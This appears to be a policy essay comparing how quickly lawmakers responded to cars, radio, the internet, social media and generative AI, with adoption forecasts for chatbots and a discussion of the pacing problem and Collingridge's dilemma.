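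When Connecticut set its speed limit in 1901, the whole country had 14,800 cars, or about one for every 5,200 people, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900-1995* (1997). Ford's Model T, usually considered the first mass-market car, did not go on sale until October 1908, so by that measure Connecticut acted seven years before the mass market began. Few voters owned a car and many resented them, so a speed limit was presumably easy to pass. *Hands Off the Wheel* quotes a legal scholar of the time who called cars "a veritable terror".

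Safety rules for car design took far longer. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, 58 years after the Model T. By then, about four in five households owned a car and around 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. The Act's first standards applied to new cars from January 1968.

A speed limit for drivers takes one sentence to write and needs only a police officer to enforce it, while a safety standard for manufacturers requires engineers to work out what a car must withstand and how to test it. A school's ban on ChatGPT in coursework resembles the speed limit, and the EU's duties on companies that build general-purpose models resemble the 1966 act. Those duties took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release, so AI developers faced rules on their product much sooner than carmakers did.

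### Seven technologies and their rules

The table uses the date each rule was adopted, not the date it took effect. The older technology adoption rates are approximate and mix ownership with use.

| Technology and start date | Binding rule | Response time | Adoption at response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (Model T, October 1908) | Connecticut speed limits, May 1901 | 7 years before the start date | 1 car per 5,200 Americans |
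| | US vehicle safety act, September 1966 | 58 years | About 80% of US households |
| Radio (scheduled broadcasting, November 1920) | Radio Act, February 1927 | 6 years | About 20% of US households |
| | Communications Act, June 1934 | 13½ years | About 65% of US households |
| Internet (commercial traffic, April 1995) | Communications Decency Act, February 1996 | 9 months | 9 to 16% of Americans |
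| | US children's privacy law, October 1998 | 3½ years | About 30% of Americans |
| | US school filtering law, December 2000 | 5½ years | About 43% of Americans |
| Social media (Facebook opens to the public, September 2006) | German law on illegal posts, June 2017 | Nearly 11 years | About half of Germans |
| | EU Digital Services Act, October 2022 | 16 years | About 58% of EU residents aged 16–74 |
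| | Australia's minimum age of 16, November 2024 | 18 years | About 80% of Australians aged 8–12 |
| Mobile phones in schools (first US network, October 1983) | State bans on pagers and phones, late 1980s | About 5 years | Under 2% of Americans |
| | Florida's ban during lessons, May 2023 | 39½ years | About 95% of US teenagers (smartphones) |
| Calculators in exams (cheap pocket models, 1972) | The SAT, a US university entrance test, allows them, March 1994 | 22 years | Nearly all US pupils |
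| Generative AI (ChatGPT, November 2022) | Utah disclosure law, March 2024 | 15 months | About 40% of Americans aged 18–64 |
| | EU AI Act, June 2024 | 18 months | Under a third of EU residents aged 16–74 |

Radio has the closest parallel to Italy's case against OpenAI. An agency again acted first under an old law, and a court then found that it lacked the power. Scheduled broadcasting began in Pittsburgh in November 1920, and the United States had more than 500 stations by 1923, according to Rosenblatt and Singer (2026), in *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up*. The Commerce Department licensed them under a 1912 law written mainly for ships. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that the department could not punish a station for broadcasting on a frequency it had not been assigned. Stations then moved to whatever frequency they liked and drowned one another out, and Congress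 passed the Radio Act ten months after the ruling.

The first binding rule on the internet came faster than any American law on chatbots. The Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996, made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down that part in June 1997 because it restricted too much lawful speech between adults. Section 230 of the act survived. It protects websites from liability for most of what their users post and, as the Daily Journal notes, is still central to internet law. The children's privacy law of 1998 also lasted, but it took effect only in April 2000, and regulators collected the first fines under it a year later.

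The Federal Trade Commission later used that privacy law to fine a social network called Xanga $1 million for letting children under 13 register without their parents' consent. The fine came in September 2006, the month Facebook opened to the general public. New statutes took another decade or more. The first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, against X, came in December 2025, more than 19 years after Facebook opened to the public. The response to social media was therefore either immediate or among the slowest in the table, depending on whether one counts the existing law or the new ones.

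The 22 years for calculators is the time the SAT's organisers took to allow them. Until 1994 they kept calculators out of the exam room, much as New York's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023. A ban takes little effort and gives pupils a clear rule, but it postpones the harder job of rewriting the questions so that they remain a useful test when everyone has the device. New York lifted its block after about four months, whereas the SAT's organisers could keep theirs for two decades because they controlled the exam room.

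### One technology, three published answers

Journalists and researchers seldom measure response times between the same start and end points. In a 2023 *New York Times* article, *The U.S. Regulates Cars, Radio and TV. When Will It Regulate A.I.?*, Philbrick looked at how long Congress took with earlier technologies. According to the trade magazine VideoAge International, a chart in the newspaper gave four years for nuclear energy, 20 for radio and 60 for railways. For radio, the table above gives six years, and Rosenblatt and Singer, who study copyright, give 71.

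The nuclear figure is just as unstable. Philbrick writes that Congress regulated nuclear power in 1946, one year after the first atomic bombs, so the chart's four years must be counted from an earlier event, perhaps the first reactor in 1942. Nuclear power was also a special case because the government had largely built the technology itself. Lawfare's *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* adds that no existing law fitted nuclear weapons, whereas older statutes already cover much of what AI does.

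Counting only federal laws makes American institutions look slower than they were. The 60-year count for railways ends in 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission. But Illinois had already tried to limit what railways could charge, until the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could regulate shipments between states (Stein, 2023). A commenter on *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, counts 23 years for aviation, from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. But Connecticut had passed a law on flying in 1911.

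### Has anyone measured the lag systematically?

Complaints that law is slow are much older than computers. *Willard Hurst, Technological Change, and the Transformation of American Public Law* quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that political and legal forms had adapted to industry only "haltingly, with great lag". The newer claim is that the lag is growing. Thierer argues in The Bridge that this is because inventors combine ever cheaper chips, sensors and networks, so each advance speeds up the next. His argument covers only technology, and the lag would grow only if law had not sped up enough to compensate.

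Very little research tests whether institutions responded faster to earlier technologies. *Regulatory lags for new technology* (2013) criticised existing studies because most modelled delays in heavily regulated industries such as insurance, and few compiled data on how long new technologies went unregulated. No study since then seems to have applied one definition of response time to a broad set of consumer technologies, let alone recorded how widely each had been adopted when institutions responded.

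Rosenblatt and Singer come closest to answering this, by comparing six ways of distributing music. They measure the time from when a technology became a mass medium for music to the last court decision or statute that significantly changed American copyright law for it. The law took 70 years for records (1901 to 1971), 71 for radio, 18 for home taping, 12 for downloaded files, 17 for on-demand streaming and 8 for user-uploaded content such as YouTube's. They conclude that the law has got faster, but warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

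The warning is justified. Another problem with the method is that recent technologies have not had time to produce long lags. YouTube launched in 2005, so its lag could not exceed 21 years in 2026, and a new statute in 2040 would raise it from 8 years to 35. In the EU the figure is already higher, at 14 years if the count ends with the 2019 copyright directive, or 19 if it ends when all 27 member states had written the directive into national law. The endpoints are also debatable. Rosenblatt and Singer end the count for radio in 1995 but describe a 2018 law that closed a gap for digital radio, and including that law would give 94 years.

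Most of the trend disappears if the timelines are measured to the first legal answer instead of the last. Congress gave composers a right to payment for recordings of their music in 1909, eight years after records became a mass product. A federal appeals court ruled in 1925 that broadcasting music counted as a public performance, only a year after Rosenblatt and Singer's start date for radio. Another federal appeals court ruled against Napster, the file-sharing service, in February 2001, less than two years after its launch. The timelines for records and radio are long because broadcasters, record companies and musicians argued for decades over who else should be paid. Some of the short timelines ended because the industry lost interest, as it did in home taping once people bought compact discs and in downloads once they had streaming.

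DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, use far more data to study a different question, how quickly other states copy a policy once one state has it. They follow 602 state policies of all kinds from the 1950s to 2020. The chance that a state without a given policy would adopt it in a given year rose from about 3 per cent in the early decades to about 5 per cent recently. At a constant 3 per cent a year, about 13 of the 48 states in the study would have a typical policy after ten years, compared with about 19 at 5 per cent.

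However, the share of policies that reached more than 20 states within ten years did not rise. Since 2000, states have mostly copied laws from states controlled by the same party, so a law can spread quickly through half the country and then stop. DellaVigna and Kim measure from the first state's law, which leaves out the time before any state acts. That time made up most of California's response time to companion chatbots.

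*Technological Innovations and Endogenous Changes in U.S. Legal Institutions, 1790-1920* (Khan, 2004) gives a more favourable account of the law. It finds that judges handled many inventions by analogy with older cases, and that larger economic changes shifted the balance between state and federal policy and changed how much the country relied on bureaucratic regulation. The law showed "a remarkable degree of flexibility" over the period. But it could have been flexible over 130 years and still slow to respond to any single invention, so the finding contradicts Dewey less than it may seem to.

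The evidence that institutions are falling further behind is mostly about adoption. Comin and Hobijn found that new technologies spread faster than old ones. Nobody has shown that legislators have become slower, and the little data available weakly suggests they have become faster. The gap could still be growing, because a legislature that cuts its response time from ten years to six falls further behind if adoption time drops from twenty years to three.

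### Forgotten products and forgotten rules

The six earlier technologies in the table all spread widely and caused trouble, which is why people still discuss them. Including technologies that failed to spread would make legislators look faster. The Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, was unveiled in December 2001 amid predictions that it would change how cities worked. About 30 states passed laws on where people could ride one before the first ordinary customers received theirs in 2003, partly because the company lobbied for access to pavements. Few people bought one, and it is now rarely cited as an example of legislators acting before a technology spread.

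Early rules that legislators or courts later dropped are also easy to miss. In the late 1980s several American states, including Maryland, banned pagers and mobile phones from schools because they associated the devices with drug dealing. Many loosened these bans after the Columbine school shooting in 1999 and the attacks of September 2001, when parents wanted to be able to reach their children. The share of schools that prohibited non-academic phone use fell from 91 per cent in 2009–10 to 66 per cent in 2015–16, as smartphones spread among teenagers. Many schools thus gave up a rule shortly before it would have been most useful. A history that begins with Florida's law of 2023 leaves this out and gives the impression that schools took 16 years to respond to the iPhone.

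A table of response times leaves out rules that were never adopted, which creates the opposite bias. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation Avoid Past Mistakes* (2025) points out that Congress had still not passed a general privacy law because members disagreed about private lawsuits, overriding state laws, and requiring companies to get consent in advance. Counting from April 1995, the start date used here for the internet, the wait was nearly 30 years, longer than most in the table.

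Some of the waiting was also deliberate. According to AEI's *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed*, both American parties agreed in 1997 that early regulation could hold back the internet, and they left most disputes to the courts. Counting those years as a slow response mistakes this choice for a failure to act in time.

### Slower, later, both or neither?

Europe gives the most direct comparison, because the same institutions dealt with both technologies. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act 16 years after Facebook opened to the public, when most residents used social networks. It adopted the AI Act 18 months after ChatGPT's release, when fewer than a third used generative AI. The EU responded to AI faster and at an earlier stage of adoption, partly because the Commission had proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed. Regret about social media probably also contributed, since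 AEI observes that the experience made politicians at every level more willing to regulate technology.

American legislators acted sooner after the technology's release with generative AI than with radio, but at a higher level of adoption. Utah's law came 15 months after ChatGPT's release, while Congress took six years to legislate on radio. But about 40 per cent of working-age adults were using generative AI by the time Utah acted, while only a fifth of households had a radio in early 1927, when Congress did. To act at radio's level of adoption, legislators would have needed a law by about July 2023, when 18 per cent of adults had tried ChatGPT. China had adopted its measures by then, but no American state had done so. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Utah, because families had to buy a radio, while ChatGPT was free to try.

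Institutions responded more slowly to AI than to the internet, measured by both time and level of adoption. Even Utah, a single state, took six months longer to act on AI than Congress took to pass the Communications Decency Act, and AI adoption was by then more than twice what internet adoption had been when Congress acted. However, the 1996 law is a poor model because its main provision never took lasting effect.

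The American response to AI looks slowest at the stage of federal law. In August 2023 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a master's degree in AI, told Philbrick that things were moving "by congressional standards, extremely quickly". More than three years later Congress had passed no general law on chatbots, although a 2025 law on sexual images published without consent covers those made with AI. If Congress passes a chatbot law before March 2029, it will still have acted faster than it did on radio. But generative AI is already more widely used than radio was when Congress legislated on it, with around 60 per cent of working-age Americans using it.

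## Can the spread of a consumer AI product be forecast in time to prepare?

A legislature that needs two years to pass a law and bring it into force should write it for the number of people who will be using the product by then. For generative AI, a simple curve drawn in early 2024 would have predicted American use in early 2026 quite well, though partly by luck. Rule-makers have much less evidence for predicting what people will use chatbots for.

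### The logistic curve

The usual formula for an S-shaped diffusion curve is the logistic:

$$A(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *A(t)* is the adoption rate at time *t*, and *L* is the saturation level, where the curve flattens. The midpoint *t₀* is the date when adoption reaches half of *L* and is growing fastest. The constant *k* sets how steep the curve is, and *e* is about 2.718.

On a logistic curve, the ratio of people who have adopted to those who eventually will but haven't yet, *A/(L − A)*, grows by the same factor in every period. If 20 of an eventual 100 people use a product, the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. If it doubles each year, it will be 0.5 next year (33 users) and 1 the year after (50 users). Anyone who knows *L*, the eventual number of adopters, can therefore draw the whole curve from two measurements.

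### Two forecasts for 2028

In Bick and colleagues' quarterly series, the share of working-age Americans using generative AI rose from 44.62 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.78 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If everyone eventually uses it, *L* is 100 per cent, and the ratio doubled over those seven quarters, from 44.62/55.38, or 0.81, to 61.78/38.22, or 1.62. At the same rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.22 in the eight quarters to the second quarter of 2028 and reach 3.58, which corresponds to 3.58/4.58, or 78 per cent, of working-age Americans using generative AI.

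The table repeats the calculation for a saturation level of 75 per cent.

| Step | *L* = 100% | *L* = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio in the third quarter of 2024 | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Ratio in the second quarter of 2026 | 1.62 | 4.67 |
| Growth over those seven quarters | × 2.01 | × 3.18 |
| Growth over the next eight quarters | × 2.22 | × 3.75 |
| Ratio in the second quarter of 2028 | 3.58 | 17.5 |
| Adoption in the second quarter of 2028 | 78% | 71% |

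The series can't be used to tell which saturation level is right, because the curves are never more than one percentage point apart between the two dates, and chance alone can move a single wave of the survey by two points. A curve of steady percentage growth with no ceiling fits the six quarters in between better than either logistic curve, although it would have more than 100 per cent of adults using AI by about the start of 2029. The forecasts depend as much on the newest data as on the ceiling. If the curves end at Harvard University's figure of 60.8 per cent for August 2026 instead, the forecasts fall to 73 and 69 per cent.

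This is a general problem with S-curves. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) describes a test on artificial data from a logistic curve with a known ceiling, in which an extremely wide range of ceilings fitted the data from the early and middle parts of the curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) discusses a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling, but argues that the rule might be trusted only if independent evidence fixes the ceiling. American adoption has passed a third of any possible ceiling, and the forecasts still disagree.

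Letting software choose the ceiling doesn't solve this. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisy data worsen this bias.

### Running the curves backwards

The two logistic curves are also wrong about the past. They put adoption at 29 and 24 per cent in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out and hardly anyone was using it. Real adoption rose much faster at first and then slowed, without the long, slow start that a logistic curve requires.

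The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, allows for a fast start. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025), which uses the model to forecast the spread of self-driving cars, describes its three parameters. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, covers people who adopt on their own initiative, and the coefficient of imitation, *q*, covers people who adopt because others have. The market potential, *N*, is the number who will ever adopt. If *A* people have adopted so far, the number of new adopters in the next period is

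$$\left(p + q\,\frac{A}{N}\right)(N - A)$$

The adoption curve is logistic when all adopters imitate others (*p* = 0), but growth is fastest on the first day when they all adopt independently (*q* = 0). A free product that received worldwide news coverage presumably had many independent adopters.

A Bass curve with no imitators can also be drawn from zero in late 2022 through the same two survey figures. It levels off at about 73 per cent and gives 69 per cent for the second quarter of 2028. Adding imitators would lower the ceiling further. But the curve is about two or three points too high in the quarters between the two figures, so it isn't clearly better than the logistic. All these forecasts for 2028 lie between 69 and 78 per cent. That range is narrow enough for a legislator who only needs to know whether most adults will be using generative AI, but too wide for anyone planning services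 for the people who never will.

### What non-users say they will do

Surveys of people who don't use chatbots are one source of independent evidence on saturation. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey of February 2026, about seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to start within 12 months, including 40 per cent who were not at all likely to. Another 16 per cent said they were somewhat likely, and 5 per cent highly likely.

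Non-users were about 51 per cent of adults, so the "highly likely" group is under 3 per cent of all adults. If they all started and nobody quit, chatbot use would rise from 49 to 52 per cent in a year, a sharp slowdown. If everyone who was somewhat likely started too, it would reach about 60 per cent, close to the recent trend. The answers can also be used to estimate a rough upper limit. Adoption would stop at about 64 per cent of adults if everyone who said they were unlikely to start never did, and at about 80 per cent if only the "not at all likely" group never started.

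There are good reasons to doubt that non-users will continue to avoid chatbots. The survey asked about only one year. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, more than cited privacy or accuracy, and interest can change when a product does. Less than a third said that not knowing how to use one was a major reason, so lessons alone would probably not persuade many of them. Some will have little choice, because their employer will add a chatbot to software they already use.

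What non-users say they plan to do can be a poor guide to long-run adoption. In 2000, when about half of American adults were online, Pew found that 57 per cent of those who weren't had no plans to go online. More than nine in ten adults use the internet today. Some of the holdouts changed their minds, and others were old and have since died, which also raised the adoption rate. Both processes are slow, so adoption may still change very little over the two years a rule-maker cares about.

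Age differences suggest a lower ceiling, at least for chatbots as they are now. In February 2026, 66 per cent of adults under 30 used them, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 30 to 49, 42 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 23 per cent of older people. ChatGPT use had risen over the previous year in every age group except the youngest. If use among young adults has levelled off at about two-thirds, older adults seem unlikely to go much higher. But Pew switched from counting everyone who had ever used ChatGPT to counting only current users, which could hide a real rise among the young.

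### Would a forecast have worked in 2024?

Pew's older figures can be used to test a forecast over the full two years. The share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT was 18 per cent in July 2023 and 23 per cent seven months later. A logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100 per cent predicts 34 per cent for early 2025 and 46 per cent for February 2026. Pew found 34 and 44 per cent. A ceiling of 75 per cent predicts 44 per cent for 2026, so the choice of ceiling hardly mattered at that stage.

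A state that made this calculation in early 2024 would have known roughly what to expect by early 2026, a few months before Ohio's deadline for school policies. But it would have been lucky, because a one-point difference in each survey result could have changed the forecast substantially. Results of 17 and 24 per cent would have produced a forecast of 58 per cent for 2026, while 19 and 22 per cent would have produced 35 per cent. The change in Pew's question also makes the match between the forecast and the actual figure a little less impressive than it looks.

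Bick and colleagues' series is just as sensitive. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, drawn through the figures for the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, predicts 56 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. Waiting one more quarter for new data raises the prediction to 61 per cent, which is almost exactly right. The series covers less than two years, so nobody can yet test a two-year forecast on it.

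### The forecasters' record

Professional and amateur AI forecasters have mostly guessed too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

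Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. They were unusually confident that AI would advance quickly, yet their median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did, so a legislator who waited for voters to demand action would have waited longer than these forecasters expected.

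Revenue is a poor measure of the number of users, however. Very few consumers pay for AI, and business purchases can double revenue while the share of adults using AI barely changes. Forecasts of use have been more accurate than forecasts of revenue. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (December 2025) found that the use of large language models was roughly on trend, though who used them and how were changing.

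The best question on use that has been scored comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It asks what share of American work hours generative AI will assist, according to later versions of Bick and colleagues' study or a similar one. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* reports the experts' forecasts as 4 per cent for 2025, 8 per cent for 2027 and 18 per cent for 2030. Todd gives the actual figure for the end of 2025 as 5.7 per cent and counts the forecast as another underestimate.

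The experts' forecast probably underestimated only the level, not the growth. The panel's organisers had shown them a starting figure of 2 per cent for late 2024, from an early version of the study, which a later version revised to about 4.1 per cent. The experts had therefore expected the share to double, while on the revised figures it rose by about two-fifths. The revenue survey also gave forecasters an out-of-date total, $4.7 billion, when the companies were already making about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, so the old number explains only part of the error in the revenue forecast.

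The experts disagree widely about later years. A quarter of them put the 2030 share at 9 per cent or less, and another quarter at 30 per cent or more. The median member of the public expected 10 per cent. An agency planning for 2030 could find expert support for very different plans.

### Forecasting what people will use it for

A school needs to know how many pupils will use a chatbot for homework, and a regulator worried about lonely teenagers needs to know how many will use one as a friend. Neither can get that number from a forecast of total use. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, about four in ten adults used chatbots to look for information, 13 per cent to get news and 10 per cent for emotional support. If use for emotional support grows in line with total use, it will reach about 15 per cent of adults when three-quarters of all adults use chatbots. That figure could be too high,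 because most of the people who haven't started using chatbots are older, and older users seldom turn to them for emotional support. It could also be too low, because one in five adults under 30 already uses them this way, and companies may design products for this purpose.

The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel expects 15 per cent of American adults to use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship by 2030, up from 6 per cent in 2025, and 30 per cent by 2040. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the experts forecast 10 per cent for 2027 and that the public forecasts 20 per cent for 2040.

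Even the starting figure of 6 per cent daily use seems high if only a tenth of adults use chatbots for emotional support at all, and fewer for companionship. The term "social interaction" may explain the difference, since it could include almost any friendly conversation with a chatbot. Forecasters who agree about the future could still give different answers because they count different kinds of use.

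In May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT's release, MaxR asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus how many customers the most popular romantic AI companion would have before 2025 (*What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI*, 2021). So someone had thought of this use in time for a legislature to prepare. The combined forecast of the 83 participants was 5.84 million. In February 2025 Metaculus closed the question as "ambiguous", meaning that it could not settle on an answer even with hindsight.

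Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters have a good record on technology and a much worse one on politics and culture. One of Nardo's examples is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The essay correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots and that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed. Extrapolating trends works for capabilities because researchers have measured them the same way for years, but there is seldom comparable data on companionship or cheating.

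Forecasts are getting cheaper. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, which used to take a team of people several weeks and thousands of dollars to answer. Their performance is less clear on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Rule-makers mostly need answers to questions of this kind. For example, a school board considering a chatbot ban wants to know how many pupils will use chatbots with the ban and how many without it, but it can observe only one of these outcomes.

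## What do the mismatched speeds imply for governance?

A forecast can tell a legislature roughly how many people will use chatbots in two years, but not whether it should hurry. Many who want it to hurry appeal to the pacing problem. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) quotes a 2011 definition by the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote of a "growing gap" between the pace of science and technology and the slower legal and ethical oversight of them. A gap does not by itself give anyone a reason to act. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

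1. Technology spreads faster than institutions make rules for it.
2. As more people use it, it does more harm and becomes harder to change.
3. Late rules therefore cost more, or achieve less, than early ones.
4. So institutions must become faster, or adoption must become slower.

These claims hold for some rules about chatbots and fail for others.

### Does the law need to catch up?

Chatbots spread faster than American and European legislators wrote new statutes, but the journals and the Chinese government kept up. The journals had rules within two months, and China's rules were in force before most people could use a domestic chatbot.

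A more basic objection is that existing laws can apply to new technology. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, observes that people who complain that the law fails to keep up seldom say what keeping up would mean. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and the existing rules of the road apply to new models of car.

Courts also have to decide the cases people bring, even when they involve technology nobody foresaw. In 1955 an English court ruled on a contract accepted by telex, a machine that sent typed messages over a wire. Earlier judges had set one rule for acceptance by telephone and another for acceptance by post, and a telex was instant like a call but written like a letter. The court chose the telephone rule, which settled the question without an act of Parliament.

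*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that the future needs protection from the law. It contends that legislators have responded to breakthroughs from the printing press to ChatGPT with special rules that favour established companies and discourage experiments, and that general legal principles made by judges would have worked better. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. That total includes voluntary standards, so it is a poor measure of how many binding duties a chatbot company has.

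Bennett Moses does not think that existing law is always enough. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), a later article of hers, describes four kinds of legal problem that new technology causes, and chatbots have caused all of them:

- **A new kind of conduct may need a special rule.** New York and California wrote one for companion chatbots.
- **It may be unclear how an old rule applies.** The judge in the Character.AI case had to consider whether ordinary product-liability law covered a chatbot.
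- **An old rule may cover too much or too little.** Britain's Online Safety Act applied to some chatbots and missed others that looked much the same to users.
- **An old rule may rest on an assumption that is no longer true.** Schools that graded essays written at home assumed that a pupil who handed in a good essay could write one.

Only some of these problems require a fast legislature. A court can settle how an old rule applies, but only after someone has suffered harm and sued, and Bennett Moses concedes that judges change the law slowly and piecemeal. Courts are much less suited to designing a detailed safety procedure for companion chatbots. Bennett Moses also argues that writing statutes in general terms, without naming a technology, is of limited help because drafters still can't foresee what later products will do.

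Even a clear law needs officials to enforce it. In *AI v. the Law*, Long counts their limited capacity as part of the pacing problem, since tools that let anyone produce convincing fakes also create more cases to investigate. A legislature that passed laws faster without hiring more investigators would only move the delay from lawmaking to enforcement.

### Who creates the gap?

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme on science, technology and society, objects to the idea that technology leads and law follows. In *Making Order* (2007), she traces it to the American sociologist William Ogburn, who argued in the 1920s that parts of a culture change at different speeds and that the slower ones must constantly adjust. She thinks the idea persists partly because of how scientists and judges present their work. Scientists win prizes for novelty, while judges must justify their decisions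 by precedent and so tend to present new ideas as old ones.

Jasanoff's example is the US Supreme Court's 1980 decision to allow a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. The chief justice wrote that a ruling on patents could no more stop scientists from exploring than King Canute could command the tides. Yet the court had recognised a new kind of property, which attracted investment and research with large consequences for society and helped to create an industry. Jasanoff returned to the theme in lectures at Oxford in November 2025. According to the summary in the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, the view of law as a follower "profoundly misrepresents" how law, science and technology shape one another.

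In The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment*, Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that if the public believes technology arrives by itself, people will debate only how to adjust to it, not whether to build it or for what purpose. The people who then advise on adjusting are often the developers. At least 26 of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies. Meanwhile, many of the national AI strategies that governments have published since at least 2017 aim to speed up adoption. In May 2023, while politicians were describing AI as a runaway horse, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes.

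Some companies also widen the gap on purpose. *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (Nelson, 2025) describes how Uber entered American cities where the law on ride-hailing was unclear and argued that its service was too new for the taxi rules. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan uses the phrase "too big to ban" for this method, in which a company grows until its customers will lobby for it. It is also called Travis's law, after Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick.

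ChatGPT's launch does not fit that pattern well. Many OpenAI employees did not notice it, and the company blocked Italian users when the regulator ordered it to stop processing their data. The critics are more persuasive about governments. A state that subsidises AI and promotes it in schools and offices is choosing faster adoption, and if it wants more time to write rules, it could start by promoting AI less. The critics explain where the gap comes from, but the gap can still do harm, for example to a teenager who depends on a chatbot with no safeguards, even if the state paid for some of the research.

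### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that societies tend to have either the knowledge or the power to control a technology, but rarely both. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Adam Thierer quotes the line in a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation.

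*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why the two conditions conflict. The design of an early technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after companies have built it into products that large numbers of people use. But wide use also makes the technology hard to control, because other products, jobs and habits come to depend on it.

Knowledge about companion chatbots followed this course, since California acted only after parents had blamed them for teenagers' deaths.

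The claim about control fits chatbots less well, because a company can change software for every user at once. Carmakers could not rebuild the cars they had already sold, so the first American safety standards applied only to new ones. OpenAI gave European users new privacy tools within 17 days of receiving the Italian regulator's list. Customers are also not firmly attached to one company, since the large providers lose more than half of their paying subscribers each year.

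Other changes are harder. A company cannot easily remove one person's data from a model it has already trained on that data. A school that wants pupils to write without help has to change most pupils' habits, and an employer may have reorganised an office around a chatbot. For chatbots, then, the dilemma is mild for rules about how the product behaves but much more serious for rules about training data or whether people should use the product for a given purpose.

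The benefits of AI also grow with use, which arguments about the speed of adoption tend to leave out. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* estimates that ChatGPT made productive online tasks at home, such as studying and looking for work, between 76 and 176 per cent more efficient. To separate ChatGPT's effect from differences between households that adopt it and those that don't, the researchers used 2021 browsing records to predict which households would find a chatbot useful. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent about as long on productive tasks as before and more time on leisure. The efficiency figure comes from a model, because browsing records show how long people spent on a site but not what they achieved there, so the true gain could be quite different. If it is even half as large, a rule that kept people from using chatbots in 2023 would have denied them a real benefit.

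### Acting at 18 per cent or at 44 per cent

In July 2023, Pew found that 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. In February 2026, it found that 44 per cent used it, though the question had changed. With about 270 million American adults, those shares are roughly 49 million and 119 million people. A rule adopted in 2026 would therefore have affected about 70 million more users than the same rule adopted in 2023.

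How much a delay adds to the burden on users depends on the rule. A five-minute age check takes almost the same total time whether it is introduced early or late, because people who join later have to pass it too. But banning a use people already rely on becomes more disruptive with delay. Someone who starts using a chatbot after the ban never gets used to the forbidden feature, while someone who has used it for two years has to find another way to work. The burden of a ban therefore grows with the number of existing users and how much they depend on the feature.

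Public support for restrictions can rise or fall as more people use AI. Users who would lose something have a reason to object and can write to a legislator, which Travis's law relies on. But experience with AI also produces complaints. New York City lifted its first block on ChatGPT in 2023 and imposed stricter limits for younger pupils in 2026, when far more of them used AI and parents had become worried about how much. Currie and colleagues warn that a long delay can end in a backlash and overly restrictive laws. In that case, the late rule would be stronger than an early one, but not necessarily better.

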